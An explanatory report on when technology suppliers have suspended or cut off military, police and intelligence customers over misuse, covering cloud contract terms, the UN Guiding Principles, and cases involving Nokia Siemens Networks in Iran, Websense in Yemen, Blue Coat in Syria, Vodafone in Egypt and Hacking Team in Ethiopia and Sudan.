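# When technology providers have suspended military or security customers over misuse

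## What it means to cut off a state customer

Armies, police forces and intelligence services buy much of their technology from private companies, including network equipment, spyware, tools for unlocking phones, cloud storage and, increasingly, AI models. Sometimes a supplier concludes that one of these customers is using its product for abuses such as spying on journalists, and stops serving it. A supplier in this position has to decide how much proof it needs, how much of the service to withdraw, and what to do if the government retaliates or buys elsewhere.

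A state customer is a government body that buys or uses a supplier's product. Misuse is use that breaks the supplier's contract or published rules, even if local law allows it. Local law is not the test because the government doing the spying often writes it. Suspension is a cut-off that the supplier can reverse. It may cover all or part of a service, and it often lasts only while the supplier checks the facts. In a termination, the supplier permanently ends the contract or licence.

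A suspension can lead to termination. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer for a material breach under its standard Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026. It may then terminate the agreement immediately if the customer cannot remedy the breach or has not done so within 30 days of the suspension.

### Decisions that resemble a cut-off for misuse

Declining to sell to a state agency is different from cutting off an existing customer. In June 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling face recognition to law enforcement and had no plans to until there was a national law (Michigan Public, 2020). Microsoft did not need evidence against any particular police force to take that position, and no force lost a tool it was already using.

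Letting a contract run out comes closer to cutting off a customer, since the customer eventually loses the service. The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed the contract in September 2017. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, according to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let the deal lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Pentagon had about nine months' warning. The reported reason was the protest, and no report describes Google accusing the Pentagon of breaking its terms. The episode did not settle Google's policy permanently. Nolan (2026), in *Employee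 revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes a new Pentagon AI contract and a workforce with much less leverage to oppose it.

A supplier that suspects misuse can also let the contract expire and say nothing, so a count of public terminations probably understates how often suppliers stop serving customers for this reason.

Amazon withdrew from a whole class of buyers when it paused police use of its face recognition technology. It announced the one-year pause on 10 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not say why it was acting then. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely, and the ACLU of Washington (2021), a civil liberties group, described it as a moratorium on sales to law enforcement.

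Under the Service Terms that AWS updated in May 2026, Amazon's moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software covers only the face comparison feature, and only when police departments use it in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing persons. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies such as the FBI, a spokesperson replied that nothing in a Justice Department disclosure showed the FBI violating it.

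The pause applied to every police department, whether or not it had misused Rekognition. Amazon has a separate rule for customers that misuse it. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon committed to suspending or terminating Rekognition access for any customer it determined was violating its acceptable use policy or legal terms.

Sometimes the supplier has no choice, because a government has ordered the cut-off or sanctions require it. Software licence keys are a less obvious example. *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that a company may need US government authorisation to renew a key even if it needed none to issue the first one. This can happen when the US government has since put the customer on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties subject to extra export restrictions. The customer loses its software just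 as it would if the supplier had chosen to cut it off, but here the government makes the judgement. AWS also reserves the right to terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase that seems wide enough to cover requests with no legal force.

### The contract tools

A supplier's main tool is its acceptable use policy, the part of its terms that lists forbidden uses. AWS incorporates its policies into its Customer Agreement by reference, so a customer that violates the acceptable use policy is in breach of contract.

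An end-user agreement applies limits on use to whoever operates the product, even when a reseller made the sale. The US State Department recommended these agreements in September 2020, in voluntary guidance for American firms whose products foreign governments could use for surveillance. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *U.S. State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), sellers who do not know the final use should require a licence that includes human rights language. They should also require resellers to carry out their own human rights due diligence, meaning continuing checks on whether the business contributes to abuse.

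An audit right lets a supplier check whether a customer is complying with its terms. AWS customers, for example, must provide information that the company reasonably requests for this purpose. Such a right is less useful against an intelligence service than against a retailer, because the answer may be classified and the supplier learns little from a flat denial. A refusal to answer could itself count as a breach, however.

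The suspension clause determines how sure the supplier must be before it cuts off a customer. AWS may suspend service "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably" determines that a customer is in material breach, or that the use poses a security risk or could expose AWS or a third party to liability. This is a much lower standard than proof in court. According to Ropes & Gray, the State Department went further in the seller's favour, advising firms to reserve a right to terminate if they find evidence of misuse "in [their] sole discretion".

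AWS can end any customer's contract, for any reason, on 30 days' notice. If it terminates for a material breach, the customer ordinarily gets 30 days to fix the breach first. Notice protects a wrongly accused customer, but it also gives a guilty one time to copy its data to another system. If AWS ends a contract without alleging a breach, the customer has a further 30 days to retrieve its data, provided it has paid its bills. AWS does not promise this to customers it terminates for breach.

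Standard terms usually give a supplier the legal power to stop serving a customer, but state customers may not be on standard terms. The AWS Service Terms allow for some "other agreement" with the customer, and a defence ministry with a large budget can bargain for longer notice or weaker suspension rights for the supplier.

The State Department guidance is unusual in setting different levels of proof for different steps. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, a seller that receives a "credible and significant" complaint should disable the product remotely, limit upgrades and support, or do both, until it has finished investigating. The seller should also have a procedure for revoking the customer's rights altogether if misuse is "substantiated". This seems sensible, since a seller can undo a mistaken suspension far more easily than a mistaken termination. But the guidance covers only foreign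 customers, so it does not apply to a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

### What the supplier can see and switch off

A supplier that cannot detect misuse gains little from a contractual right to act on it. How much a supplier can technically and legally see of a customer's use depends mostly on where the product runs.

When a customer owns the equipment and keeps it in its own building, the supplier knows what it sold and what the customer's engineers ask its support desk, and it may not know even that. *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, from the responsible-business consultancy BSR, points out that vendors who rely on sales partners often lack full insight into who receives their products and how those buyers use them. The supplier can refuse spare parts, training and upgrades, but the equipment keeps working until it breaks or becomes outdated.

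Suppliers have more control over software that needs updates or licence keys. The program runs on the customer's machines, so the supplier normally cannot see the data it collects, though some products report their version or licence status back. But the supplier can refuse each licence renewal, and withholding updates can affect the customer sooner. A tool for breaking into phones, for example, loses its value as phone makers repair the flaws it exploits. For this reason the State Department preferred keys that expire to permanent activation, and cloud access to installation on the customer's premises, according to Ropes & Gray.

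A service that runs on the supplier's own machines is the easiest to switch off. The supplier can close one account or feature without the customer's help and leave the rest running. Its business records, such as invoices and usage totals, show how much storage a ministry uses and which products it pays for, but it may have no right to look at what the ministry stores. AWS, for example, agrees not to access or use customer content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law.

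An AI developer may see a great deal or very little of what a state customer does with its model, depending on which service the customer uses to access it. On Bedrock, its platform for running AI models, AWS may use automated systems to detect harmful content and possible violations of its own rules or those of the model's developer. AWS may also pass usage information to that developer, but that permission excludes the customer's content. Customers of a different product, Claude Platform on AWS, authorise AWS to send their content to Anthropic for processing.

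Some arrangements are mixed. With its Outposts service, AWS installs machines on the customer's premises but still owns them. It has a right to enter the premises and to inspect and remove the machines, which may carry tamper monitoring. It is harder to say whether an army would let AWS technicians in to remove them.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The contract sets out what a supplier may do, but companies and their critics mostly use the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to decide what it ought to do. The principles are a standard of conduct and do not create legal liability. Under Principle 11, a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond compliance with national law and exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations. The commentary on Principle 13 counts state bodies among a company's business relationships, so the responsibility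 also covers sales to a ministry. A 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council applied the principles to technology firms, which must anticipate and address harm from the use of their products. One of its examples is a state that uses technology for extrajudicial surveillance.

How much a firm must do depends on how closely it is involved. Under Principle 19, a firm that causes harm should stop. A firm that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct, to reduce any remaining harm. The decision is less clear-cut if the firm has not contributed but its product or service connects it to the abuse through a customer. It should then weigh its leverage, the importance of the relationship to its business, the severity of the abuse, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm human rights.

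Suppliers cannot assume they belong in that last position, though they like to place themselves there. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) notes in *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) that a technology company can contribute to harm even when a third party does the harm with the company's product.

A firm should first use its leverage over the customer or, if it has none, try to gain some, for instance by acting together with others. Only if that fails should it consider ending the relationship, and it should then take account of credible assessments of the harm that leaving might do, since the same cloud contract might support both a surveillance archive and an ambulance service. Leaving also means giving up its influence, perhaps to a less scrupulous competitor. Still, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the firm needs to see change. If it stays while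 the abuse continues, the United Nations text requires it to be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm, and to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

The Principles call for due diligence and, in complex cases, independent expert advice, but they do not say how certain a firm must be before it suspends a customer. Their closest thing to a test is a passage on criminal complicity, which describes aiding and abetting as knowingly giving practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect on a crime. That test is for convicting a company, so a firm that waited to meet it before suspending a customer would already be exposed to prosecution.

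### Private judgement of state conduct

Many people object to suppliers cutting off a state customer, at least when it is an elected government. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected the supplier's executives. They rarely see the intelligence that might justify a programme, and they may shut down a lawful one that saves lives.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, takes the worry seriously but defends a role for companies. Writing about Microsoft's decision that year to block an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its services, he asks where such a firm should stop, and whether one that objects to a surveillance programme on its cloud should also worry about the same government's use of Word, Excel or Windows. He also warns that if cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers,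 particularly foreign ones, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in these decisions.

The usual reply is that a firm is responsible for what it supplies, and that it is deciding what happens with its own product without claiming authority over security policy. The government can still build or buy a replacement. Berger adds that the checks the objection relies on may not be working, because courts tend to defer to the executive on national security and an agency criticized for missing an attack has a strong incentive to watch more people.

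The reply is convincing where the customer has alternatives and the firm withdraws a specific service on good evidence. It is weaker where no substitute exists, because withdrawal then works much like a veto. Even if Berger is right about courts, that shows only that somebody should be checking, and a company with a large contract to lose or a staff revolt to calm is not a neutral judge. The objection has much less force when the government is unelected or controls its courts.

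### Five questions for each case

Much of this disagreement turns on facts that differ from one cut-off to the next. Five questions bring them out.

1. What triggered the decision? It may have been a press investigation, a complaint, pressure from staff or the firm's own monitoring. A firm that acts only after bad publicity may have known for some time.
2. What evidence did the firm have? Business records, customer content and forensic evidence (technical traces on a device or network that show which tool someone used on it) support different conclusions, and some firms have had only published allegations to go on.
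3. Who made the decision? A compliance team applying a written rule is in a different position from a chief executive with a contract at stake, or from an export authority that leaves the firm no choice.
4. What exactly did the firm cut off, and for how long? An announcement that a company has "ended" its work with an army may refer to one product, one unit or one account.
5. How did the government respond? It may deny the misuse, negotiate, move to another supplier or punish the firm.

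## Network equipment and web filters in Iran, Egypt, Syria and Yemen, 2009–2013

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

In the second half of 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks (NSN), a joint venture between Nokia and Siemens that made equipment for phone networks, supplied a monitoring centre to TCI, Iran's state-owned telecom operator. Iran, like most countries, requires phone networks to support lawful interception, the access to communications that operators must by law give the authorities. Ordinary network equipment can copy a call once someone specifies which line to intercept and where to send the data. The authorities receive and record the calls at the monitoring centre. In a statement on 22 June 2009, *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran*, NSN said that the centre it sold could monitor local voice calls but not international calls or internet traffic.

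By then Iranians were protesting against the result of that month's presidential election, the government was cracking down, and press reports were linking NSN to the surveillance. Some Nokia customers in Iran tried to organise a boycott, according to Harris and Morris (2009). The OpenNet Initiative, a research group that documents internet filtering, noted in *Senators Want To Punish Nokia, Siemens Over Iran* (2009) that two US senators wanted to bar companies that exported such technology to Iran from federal contracts. In February 2010 the European Parliament's *Resolution on Iran* (2010) criticised NSN by name for supplying "censorship and surveillance technology", which it said was instrumental in the arrest of dissidents.

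NSN at first defended the sale as legally required and compliant with export rules. A year later, on 2 June 2010, its head of marketing and corporate affairs, Barry French, told a European Parliament hearing that the company should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance, according to its published *Statement to the [European Parliament] Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*. The chief executive, Rajeev Suri, called the sale "a mistake" in NSN's *Sustainability report 2010* (2010).

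Nokia Siemens Networks (NSN) completed the sale of its whole monitoring business to Perusa, a private investment firm, on 31 March 2009. This was more than two months before the protests began, so the sale cannot have been a response to the crackdown. It also did not take the monitoring centre away from TCI. That June, NSN gave a commercial reason for the sale, saying that the business mostly served customers other than telecom operators. In 2010, after talks with the Iranian lawyer and Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, the company said it had halted all work on monitoring centres in Iran in 2009 because of credible reports of political surveillance. That account is consistent with the earlier sale if some work remained afterwards.

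The evidence was also fairly general. The reports concerned the use of communications technology to suppress dissent in Iran, and nobody seems to have shown publicly which arrests, if any, depended on NSN's centre. Several activists believed that the authorities had found them by tracking their phones' locations, which the centre could not do. NSN therefore acted on a pattern of abuse by the customer, without proof that its own product had been involved. Its technology may still have contributed to arrests, since its ordinary network equipment also permitted interception and a recorded call can incriminate someone without locating them.

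The clearest decision came in early 2010, when NSN's executive board stopped accepting new customers in Iran. The company was still willing to extend contracts for equipment it had already installed, apart from monitoring centres, and Iran's operators kept their networks running. EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* (2010) reported that NSN also kept selling the interception functions built into network equipment in other markets.

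Iran also had another supplier, Huawei. The US congressman Frank Wolf (2011) put a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into the Congressional Record under the title *Article of Chinese Telecom Firm Huawei's Role in Enabling Iran's State Security Network*. The newspaper's reporters found that Huawei's business grew as NSN and the Swedish firm Ericsson pulled back. In 2011 Huawei signed a contract to install equipment at Iran's largest mobile operator for a system that let police track people by the location of their phones, which NSN's monitoring centre could not do. Huawei was already a major supplier before 2009, so it might have won some of this work anyway. It defended itself much as NSN had, saying it was meeting international specifications for lawful interception.

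Sanctions eventually did more than NSN's own policy to get it out of Iran. In December 2011 the company told its Iranian staff that it would take on no new business from 1 January and would gradually reduce its existing commitments, according to *Nokia Siemens venture to reduce its business in Iran* (2011). In its letter, NSN said it was unlikely to get export licences and could move very little money out of the country, Virki reported in *Nokia Siemens to ramp down Iran operations*. These problems had little to do with human rights. Huawei promised to limit its growth in Iran the same month.

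### Websense in Yemen

Websense, an American maker of web filters, had a written policy against selling to governments or internet providers engaged in government-imposed censorship, with an exception for some filtering of pornography. If it discovered such a customer after the sale, it was to "remove our technology and capabilities from the project". In August 2009 the OpenNet Initiative reported that Yemen's two national internet providers, YemenNet and TeleYemen, were using Websense to block sex education and privacy tools as well as pornography.

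Websense investigated and acted within days. It told the researchers that it had identified the subscriptions and stopped their database downloads, according to *Websense Bars Yemen's Government from Further Software Updates*. Its business records were apparently enough to find the customer once someone had told it where to look, and they might have been enough earlier. *Yemenis Should Be Incensed At Websense*, a commentary on Slashdot, argued that an order from a national provider in a country with so little press freedom should have raised suspicion at the start. Websense's general counsel conceded in 2009 that things occasionally "slip through the cracks", as Sonne and Stecklow (2011) reported in *U.S. Products Help Block Mideast Web*.

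A filter of this kind consists of software and a list that sorts millions of web addresses into categories. The internet provider chooses which categories to block, and the software refuses requests for any address in them. Most Websense installations downloaded a new list every day because new sites appear constantly. Many of these are proxies, which fetch a blocked page on the user's behalf so that the filter checks only the proxy's address. If the maker withholds updates, the software still runs and the sites it already blocked stay blocked. But users can reach proxies that opened after the last update and use them to visit blocked sites, so the filter becomes less effective as new proxies appear.

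Losing a vendor's updates probably affects political censorship least, because internet providers can add addresses of their own. Noman and York (2011), in *West Censoring East*, found that state providers in the region did so for local opposition sites that the commercial lists had missed. The commercial lists were also weaker on Arabic content than on English. An entry that a Yemeni official typed in still works without updates from California, although it is less useful to the censor once people can find a working proxy.

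The updates may not have stopped. In August 2010 YemenNet was blocking the OpenNet Initiative's website, which Websense had wrongly listed as a proxy-avoidance tool. About ten days after the researchers confirmed the block, Websense reclassified the site as an educational institution, and it became accessible in Yemen shortly afterwards. YemenNet also blocked the "www" address of York's personal site, which Websense listed under sex, but not the address without "www", which Websense did not list. Noman and York inferred that Yemen was still receiving Websense's lists a year after the cut-off, but said they could not establish this definitively.

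The blocks may have come from a newer filter made by Netsweeper, a Canadian company, which YemenNet was using by January 2011. The wording on the block pages ("Proxy Anonymizer" and "Pornography") did not match Websense's own category names. But if Netsweeper's filter was responsible, the match between Websense's listings and what YemenNet blocked would be quite a coincidence. Websense declined to comment to the *Wall Street Journal*.

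Yemen replaced Websense with Netsweeper within about 17 months. Netsweeper advertised that its filter could block content to meet government rules based on "social, religious or political ideals", so it was unlikely to object to the use that had troubled Websense.

### Blue Coat in Syria

Blue Coat Systems, another American company, made appliances that sit between users and the internet. They store copies of popular pages, scan for viruses, filter content and can record who visits which site. A US trade embargo barred the company from selling to the Syrian government, so it had no contract with that government to suspend.

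Telecomix, a group of activist hackers, obtained 54 gigabytes of log files from Blue Coat devices in Syria, covering 22 July to 5 August 2011. According to the Syrian press freedom group SCM, the logs showed the state telecom company filtering and monitoring web traffic. Blue Coat first denied that its equipment had been sold to Syria, then acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were active there and had been communicating with servers it controlled, according to Citizen Lab (2013), a research group at the University of Toronto. *Behind Blue Coat* (Dalek and Senft, November 2011) documented more devices in Syria and others in Burma.

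In late 2010, Blue Coat shipped 14 appliances, worth an estimated $700,000, to a distributor in Dubai that had named Iraq's communications ministry as the buyer in its order, according to RPX's *Blue Coat Appliances Used by Syria to Block and Monitor Web Usage* (2011). Blue Coat believed that 13 of them had ended up in Syria, and it is unclear what happened to the other one.

The story about Iraq may explain how Blue Coat came to ship the machines, but in the months that followed, the company had signs in its own systems that its products were running under an embargoed government, whether or not anyone there looked at them. A device that contacts its maker's servers reveals its internet address, which usually shows what country it is in. Sonne and Stecklow quote the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain as saying that filter makers could go further and build in a signal that reports exactly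 what filtering is taking place, but "their customer wouldn't like it".

Being able to see the machines also did not mean that Blue Coat could switch them off. It could refuse to send updates, as Websense had in Yemen, but the appliances were in the state telecom company's buildings. Without updates, they could still apply the rules the telecom company's engineers had already set and keep writing logs.

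The US government focused on the buyers. The Commerce Department put the customers in the United Arab Emirates on its Entity List, according to TechYes' *Telecomix hackers helping Syrians detect and avoid government Blue Coat* (2011). After its investigation, the distributor, not Blue Coat, paid a civil penalty, which Powell puts at $2.8 million in *Blue Coat Pushed to Meet International Obligations*. In June 2013, Blue Coat said it had been cooperating with the investigation since 2011 and blamed third parties for illegally transferring its products (Blue Coat, 2013).

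The offence was shipping the machines to Syria, which was under embargo, and it would have been an offence even if Syria had used them only to scan for viruses. Blue Coat's products were also blocking websites in Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it could sell legally. When Sonne and Stecklow asked about those countries, a Blue Coat spokesman made much the same point as McAfee, a competitor, which said that what a customer did with a product was "beyond our control". Without an embargo on those countries, Blue Coat apparently saw no reason to stop selling there.

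### Vodafone in Egypt

In Egypt, it was the government that ordered all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas, on 28 January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Vodafone, the British company that ran one of the three networks, complied and said Egyptian law required it to, according to RCR Wireless' *Egypt restricts mobile operations*. Vodafone restored voice calls the next morning.

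Vodafone also argued that the authorities could close the network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore. Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011) carries the statement, in which the company said there were "no legal or practical options" except to comply. This is plausible, though Vodafone had the most reason to believe it. An operator in this position also can't put pressure on the government by withdrawing service. If Vodafone had shut down its Egyptian business in protest, it would have cut off its own subscribers, which is what the government wanted.

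The text messages are harder to excuse. The authorities used emergency powers in Egypt's telecoms law to make all three operators send messages that officials had written. An Associated Press reporter received one on 30 January that urged "honest and loyal men to confront the traitors and criminals" and named the sender only as "Vodafone" (Satter 2011). On 3 February Vodafone said publicly that it had protested to the authorities and that all such messages should be clearly attributable. NDN's *Vodafone "Forced" to Send Pro-Government Messages in Egypt* (2011) reproduces the statement. By then the messages had been going out under the company's name since the start of the protests.

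In *How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?* (2011), the Institute for Human Rights and Business objected to the legal defence. It accepted that companies must normally obey the state, but argued that under current ideas of corporate responsibility it was no longer enough to say they had "no other choice". The UN Guiding Principles took the same position a few months later. It's hard to see what Vodafone could have refused that Friday, with staff in the country and soldiers on the streets. It had more choice earlier, when negotiating its licence and planning for such an order, and later, in how quickly it told customers who had written the messages sent to them.

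### Shared principles and export controls

In March 2013, operators and equipment makers including Vodafone and NSN launched the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue with shared principles on freedom of expression and privacy. Members agreed to assess human rights risks, set up procedures for evaluating government requests, look for ways to limit the harm from unlawful ones, and report on their progress each year. Each company could decide for itself when to refuse a request. These commitments gave local managers a procedure to follow and colleagues at headquarters to call, though the principles could not change the law that Vodafone had faced in Egypt.

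NSN's 2010 human rights policy had already committed it to due diligence on how customers might use its technology, and it began building checks into its sales process to flag deals that needed closer review. These measures applied before a sale, when NSN had the most control. Once TCI owned the monitoring centre, NSN had little left to withdraw.

Governments moved more slowly. The European Parliament called for a ban on exporting surveillance technology to countries such as Iran in February 2010, but at the hearing that June a European Commission official, Rolf Timans, rejected legal restrictions in favour of voluntary agreements. In March 2012, however, the EU agreed to ban sales to Iran of telecom equipment that could be used to monitor speech, according to The Verge Today's *ZTE follows Huawei's lead, promises to curb Iran business*. The ban covered only Iran, which was already under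 heavy sanctions over its nuclear programme.

Broader controls followed in December 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate their export rules for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members added two kinds of surveillance product to the list of items that need a government licence to export. The first was equipment that analyses internet traffic across a whole network and searches it for particular people. The second was the systems used to install and control spyware, which secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer. An ordinary web filter like the one Websense sold to Yemen would probably still have fallen outside the first definition.

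## Hacking Team in Ethiopia and Sudan, 2012–2016

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. On 5 July 2015 hackers published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, contracts, invoices and source code. Some of the emails show executives arguing over whether to keep serving Ethiopia, and others show how the company cut off Sudan. The leak let outsiders compare the company's public statements about misuse with its managers' private emails.

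Hacking Team's main product, Remote Control System (RCS), infects a computer or phone and can then copy files and passwords, record Skype calls, and turn on the camera and microphone.

### The customer policy

In its 2013 customer policy, Hacking Team promised to sell only to governments, assess buyers before a sale and investigate reports of abuse. Its contracts required customers to obey applicable law. If they broke the terms, the company could suspend support, after which "the product soon becomes useless". Hacking Team's *Partner Policy*, written for resellers, said that a panel of technical experts and legal advisers reviewed potential sales. According to Citizen Lab's *Hacking Team and the Targeting of Ethiopian Journalists* (2014), the company said elsewhere that this panel could veto any sale.

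The leaked files contain more about legal vetting than about human rights. The law firm Bird & Bird regularly advised Hacking Team on which countries it could sell to under Italian law, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Documents Confirm Hacking Team Sells Spyware to Repressive Countries* (2015). The firm's reports summarised the concerns of human rights groups but did not assess them. When Hacking Team asked about Bahrain in 2013, the lawyers noted violations of free expression there but found no legal bar to a sale. Bahrain's defence ministry bought RCS that year.

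Hacking Team was inconsistent about how much proof it needed before cutting off a customer. Days after the leak, its spokesman, Eric Rabe, said in an interview with Bastashevski (2015), in *Hacking Team*, that the company began its investigations by calling the accused client. He said it did not "have to prove a legal case" because it was making a business decision. But in a letter to Human Rights Watch a month later, Hacking Team (2015) said that Ethiopia's contract had stayed in place after a suspension because the company "could not demonstrate violations" of it.

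### How the company could disable its spyware

Customers ran RCS themselves, on their own premises. An infected device sent its data to a "collector" server that the customer controlled. The data first passed through a chain of servers in other countries, which Hacking Team called "anonymizers". This chain made it hard for anyone who found the spyware to tell which government was using it.

Hacking Team's slowest way to disable a customer's system was to stop updating it, because old spyware becomes easier to detect as security researchers and antivirus makers learn to recognise it. Customers needed a licence file from the company to install an update. The company could also restrict the licence, and in 2015 it put Ethiopia on a "read-only" one.

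Hacking Team also had a faster method, which it kept from its customers. Motherboard's *Leaked Emails Show Hacking Team Lied to Its Rascal Customers* describes an internal "Crisis Procedure" for cases such as a copy of the spyware leaking online. Each customer's copies carried a hidden watermark, so staff could trace a copy to its customer and shut down the anonymizer that connected the infected devices to that customer. The leaked source code also included a script that disabled the collector until someone restarted it. Chief executive David Vincenzetti denied that the company had any such backdoor.

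The watermarks also let Hacking Team check an accusation against a customer if it had a copy of the spyware. The company could not tell from a watermark whether the target was a criminal or a journalist, and it maintained that it had no access to information about whom its customers targeted or why. But its staff repeatedly asked Ethiopian officials about intended targets so they could help write more convincing bait messages, according to Human Rights Watch's (2015) review of the emails.

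### The attacks on Ethiopian journalists

Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency (INSA) had been a Hacking Team customer since at least 2011. On 20 December 2013, someone tried three times in two hours to infect the devices of two employees of Ethiopian Satellite Television (ESAT), a broadcaster run by Ethiopians abroad and often critical of their government. One employee was in Belgium and the other in Virginia. The malicious files arrived over Skype from the account of a man who used to work with ESAT.

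The employees did not open the files, so Citizen Lab examined the files themselves rather than infected devices. When the researchers ran them, the spyware contacted a server whose security certificate listed "HT srl", Hacking Team's legal name, as the issuer. Citizen Lab found similar certificates on servers registered to the company's Milan address and its chief operating officer, Giancarlo Russo.

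The attacks resumed in November 2014, and on 19 December the attacker sent spyware to ESAT's managing director, Neamin Zeleke. Citizen Lab's *Hacking Team Reloaded*, published in March 2015, connected the attacker to an internet address belonging to Ethiopia's state telecom company and to a computer named "INSA-PC".

They also found signs that Hacking Team was still supporting this customer. On 19 November 2014, a security researcher released Detekt, a tool that recognised RCS by certain phrases in its code. Detekt caught the spyware that ESAT received in early November but missed the December version, which no longer contained those phrases. Hacking Team had probably changed its software to avoid Detekt and sent INSA the update, about ten months after the first report.

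### The decision on Ethiopia

Rabe publicly complained that Citizen Lab was relying on what it believed "must be true", but a Hacking Team software architect wrote internally that the researchers "know they are right" (Peterson, 2015, *What it took for Ethiopia to lose access to hacking tools*). The company shut down the infrastructure supporting Ethiopia, and Vincenzetti ordered a temporary suspension.

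Hacking Team then emailed its contact at INSA to ask for a "detailed explanation". INSA replied that it considered Zeleke a leader of a terrorist organisation, not a journalist. It said he belonged to Ginbot 7, an opposition group that the government had declared terrorist in 2011. The reply amounted to an admission that INSA had targeted him, although a government spokesman had said in 2014 that Ethiopia did not use Hacking Team's products. Russo concluded that the Ethiopians seemed to be "compliant with their own law", and Human Rights Watch found no sign in the emails that the company asked anything more.

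Many questions remained, including whether INSA had any evidence against Zeleke. The contract required customers to follow applicable law, and Zeleke worked in the United States. Citizen Lab pointed out that an American was already suing Ethiopia, arguing that such attacks violated US wiretapping law.

On 19 March Daniele Milan, the operations manager, told colleagues that INSA was pressing to resume service. He thought the company should end the relationship because of "recurring media exposure and resulting technical issues". Champagne's *Ethiopie : le révélateur de l'éthique de Hacking Team* reproduces the exchange that followed. Russo saw two options. The company could stop serving INSA, citing export rules or the misuse that had exposed the product, but it would have to justify this carefully because the maintenance contract was still running. Or it could offer a new agreement under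 which a support employee chosen by Hacking Team would supervise operations in Ethiopia and review each planned attack.

Rabe preferred to drop the client. He wrote that a client like this could hurt future sales and expose the company to lawsuits, and that by dropping it the company could at least say in its defence that it had acted once it knew. Milan also wanted to close the account, but acknowledged in another email that "700k is a relevant sum".

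The executives reinstated the licence, according to The Intercept, and in May they offered INSA a contract with more training and on-site supervision, at a higher price. INSA had not signed when its read-only licence expired in June. An account manager was still hoping for a renewal on 1 July, four days before the leak.

### Concern about abuse or exposure

The emails are mostly about exposure. Rabe wrote that the Ethiopians could argue about whether their target was justified, but that "the issue is their incompetent use" of the tools. The Ethiopians had reused an email address from an earlier attack, which helped Citizen Lab connect the two attacks. The closest to an exception is a message, quoted by Human Rights Watch, from an employee who worried that continuing would show the company did not take its own policies seriously, though this was also partly a worry about how the company would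 look.

In the contract Hacking Team offered in May, Russo proposed a supervisor to prevent technical mistakes, such as changes to firewall settings. Nothing in the proposal would have stopped INSA from targeting another journalist, and if the supervision had worked, INSA would have become harder to catch. The arrangement would also have put a Hacking Team employee beside the officers planning the attacks, making it very difficult for the company to keep saying that it did not know the targets.

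Turkey's national police faced a similar accusation in 2013, when a press report linked Hacking Team's software to an attack on an American. The police denied involvement. Vincenzetti wrote that "all options are on the table", including ending support, but the police were still customers in 2015.

Hacking Team objected that the leak was partial because it left out phone calls and meetings. The emails support this objection. Russo mentions a talk with Vincenzetti that morning, and Rabe refers to a conversation in Dubai. People also choose arguments they expect to persuade their colleagues, so a manager with moral doubts might well have written about lost sales instead. The emails are therefore weaker evidence of motive than of payments, offers and dates.

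Vincenzetti (2015), in *Hacking Team Additional Statement re Hacking Team Practices in Ethiopia*, wrote that Hacking Team suspended support in 2014 and ended all business in early 2015. The emails contradict the second claim, since the company was offering INSA a new contract in May. They are less decisive on the first. They record a dispute in late 2014 over training and a new user agreement, and a manager could have ordered a suspension by phone. But Rabe told Peterson that during the suspension INSA could still collect data from existing surveillance and could not select new targets. This is hard to reconcile with the December attack on Zeleke, unless the suspension began only in the last days of the year. Even by Rabe's account, the suspension would not have protected people whose devices INSA had already infected.

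### Sudan and the UN panel

Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service signed a contract for RCS on 29 June 2012, according to ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'*. The agency paid €960,000 that year in two equal transfers. Hacking Team was still training the agency's officers in January 2014, when an engineer reported that most of them had trouble typing a username.

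In June 2014 a UN panel monitoring sanctions over the conflict in Darfur asked Hacking Team about sales to Sudan. The company did not reply for months. It cut off the Sudanese account on 24 November. In an email that month Russo described Sudan as "unofficially suspended, on-hold" and explained that the company was negotiating export limits with the Italian government, which considered Sudan the most sensitive country. He did not mention how the Sudanese had used the software.

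The suspension deprived Sudan of only about five weeks of the service it had paid for. Its subscription was due to end on 31 December, according to Motherboard's *Here Are All the Sketchy Government Agencies Buying Hacking Team's Spy Tech*. Sudan's status on an internal customer list was "Not officially supported" instead of "Expired".

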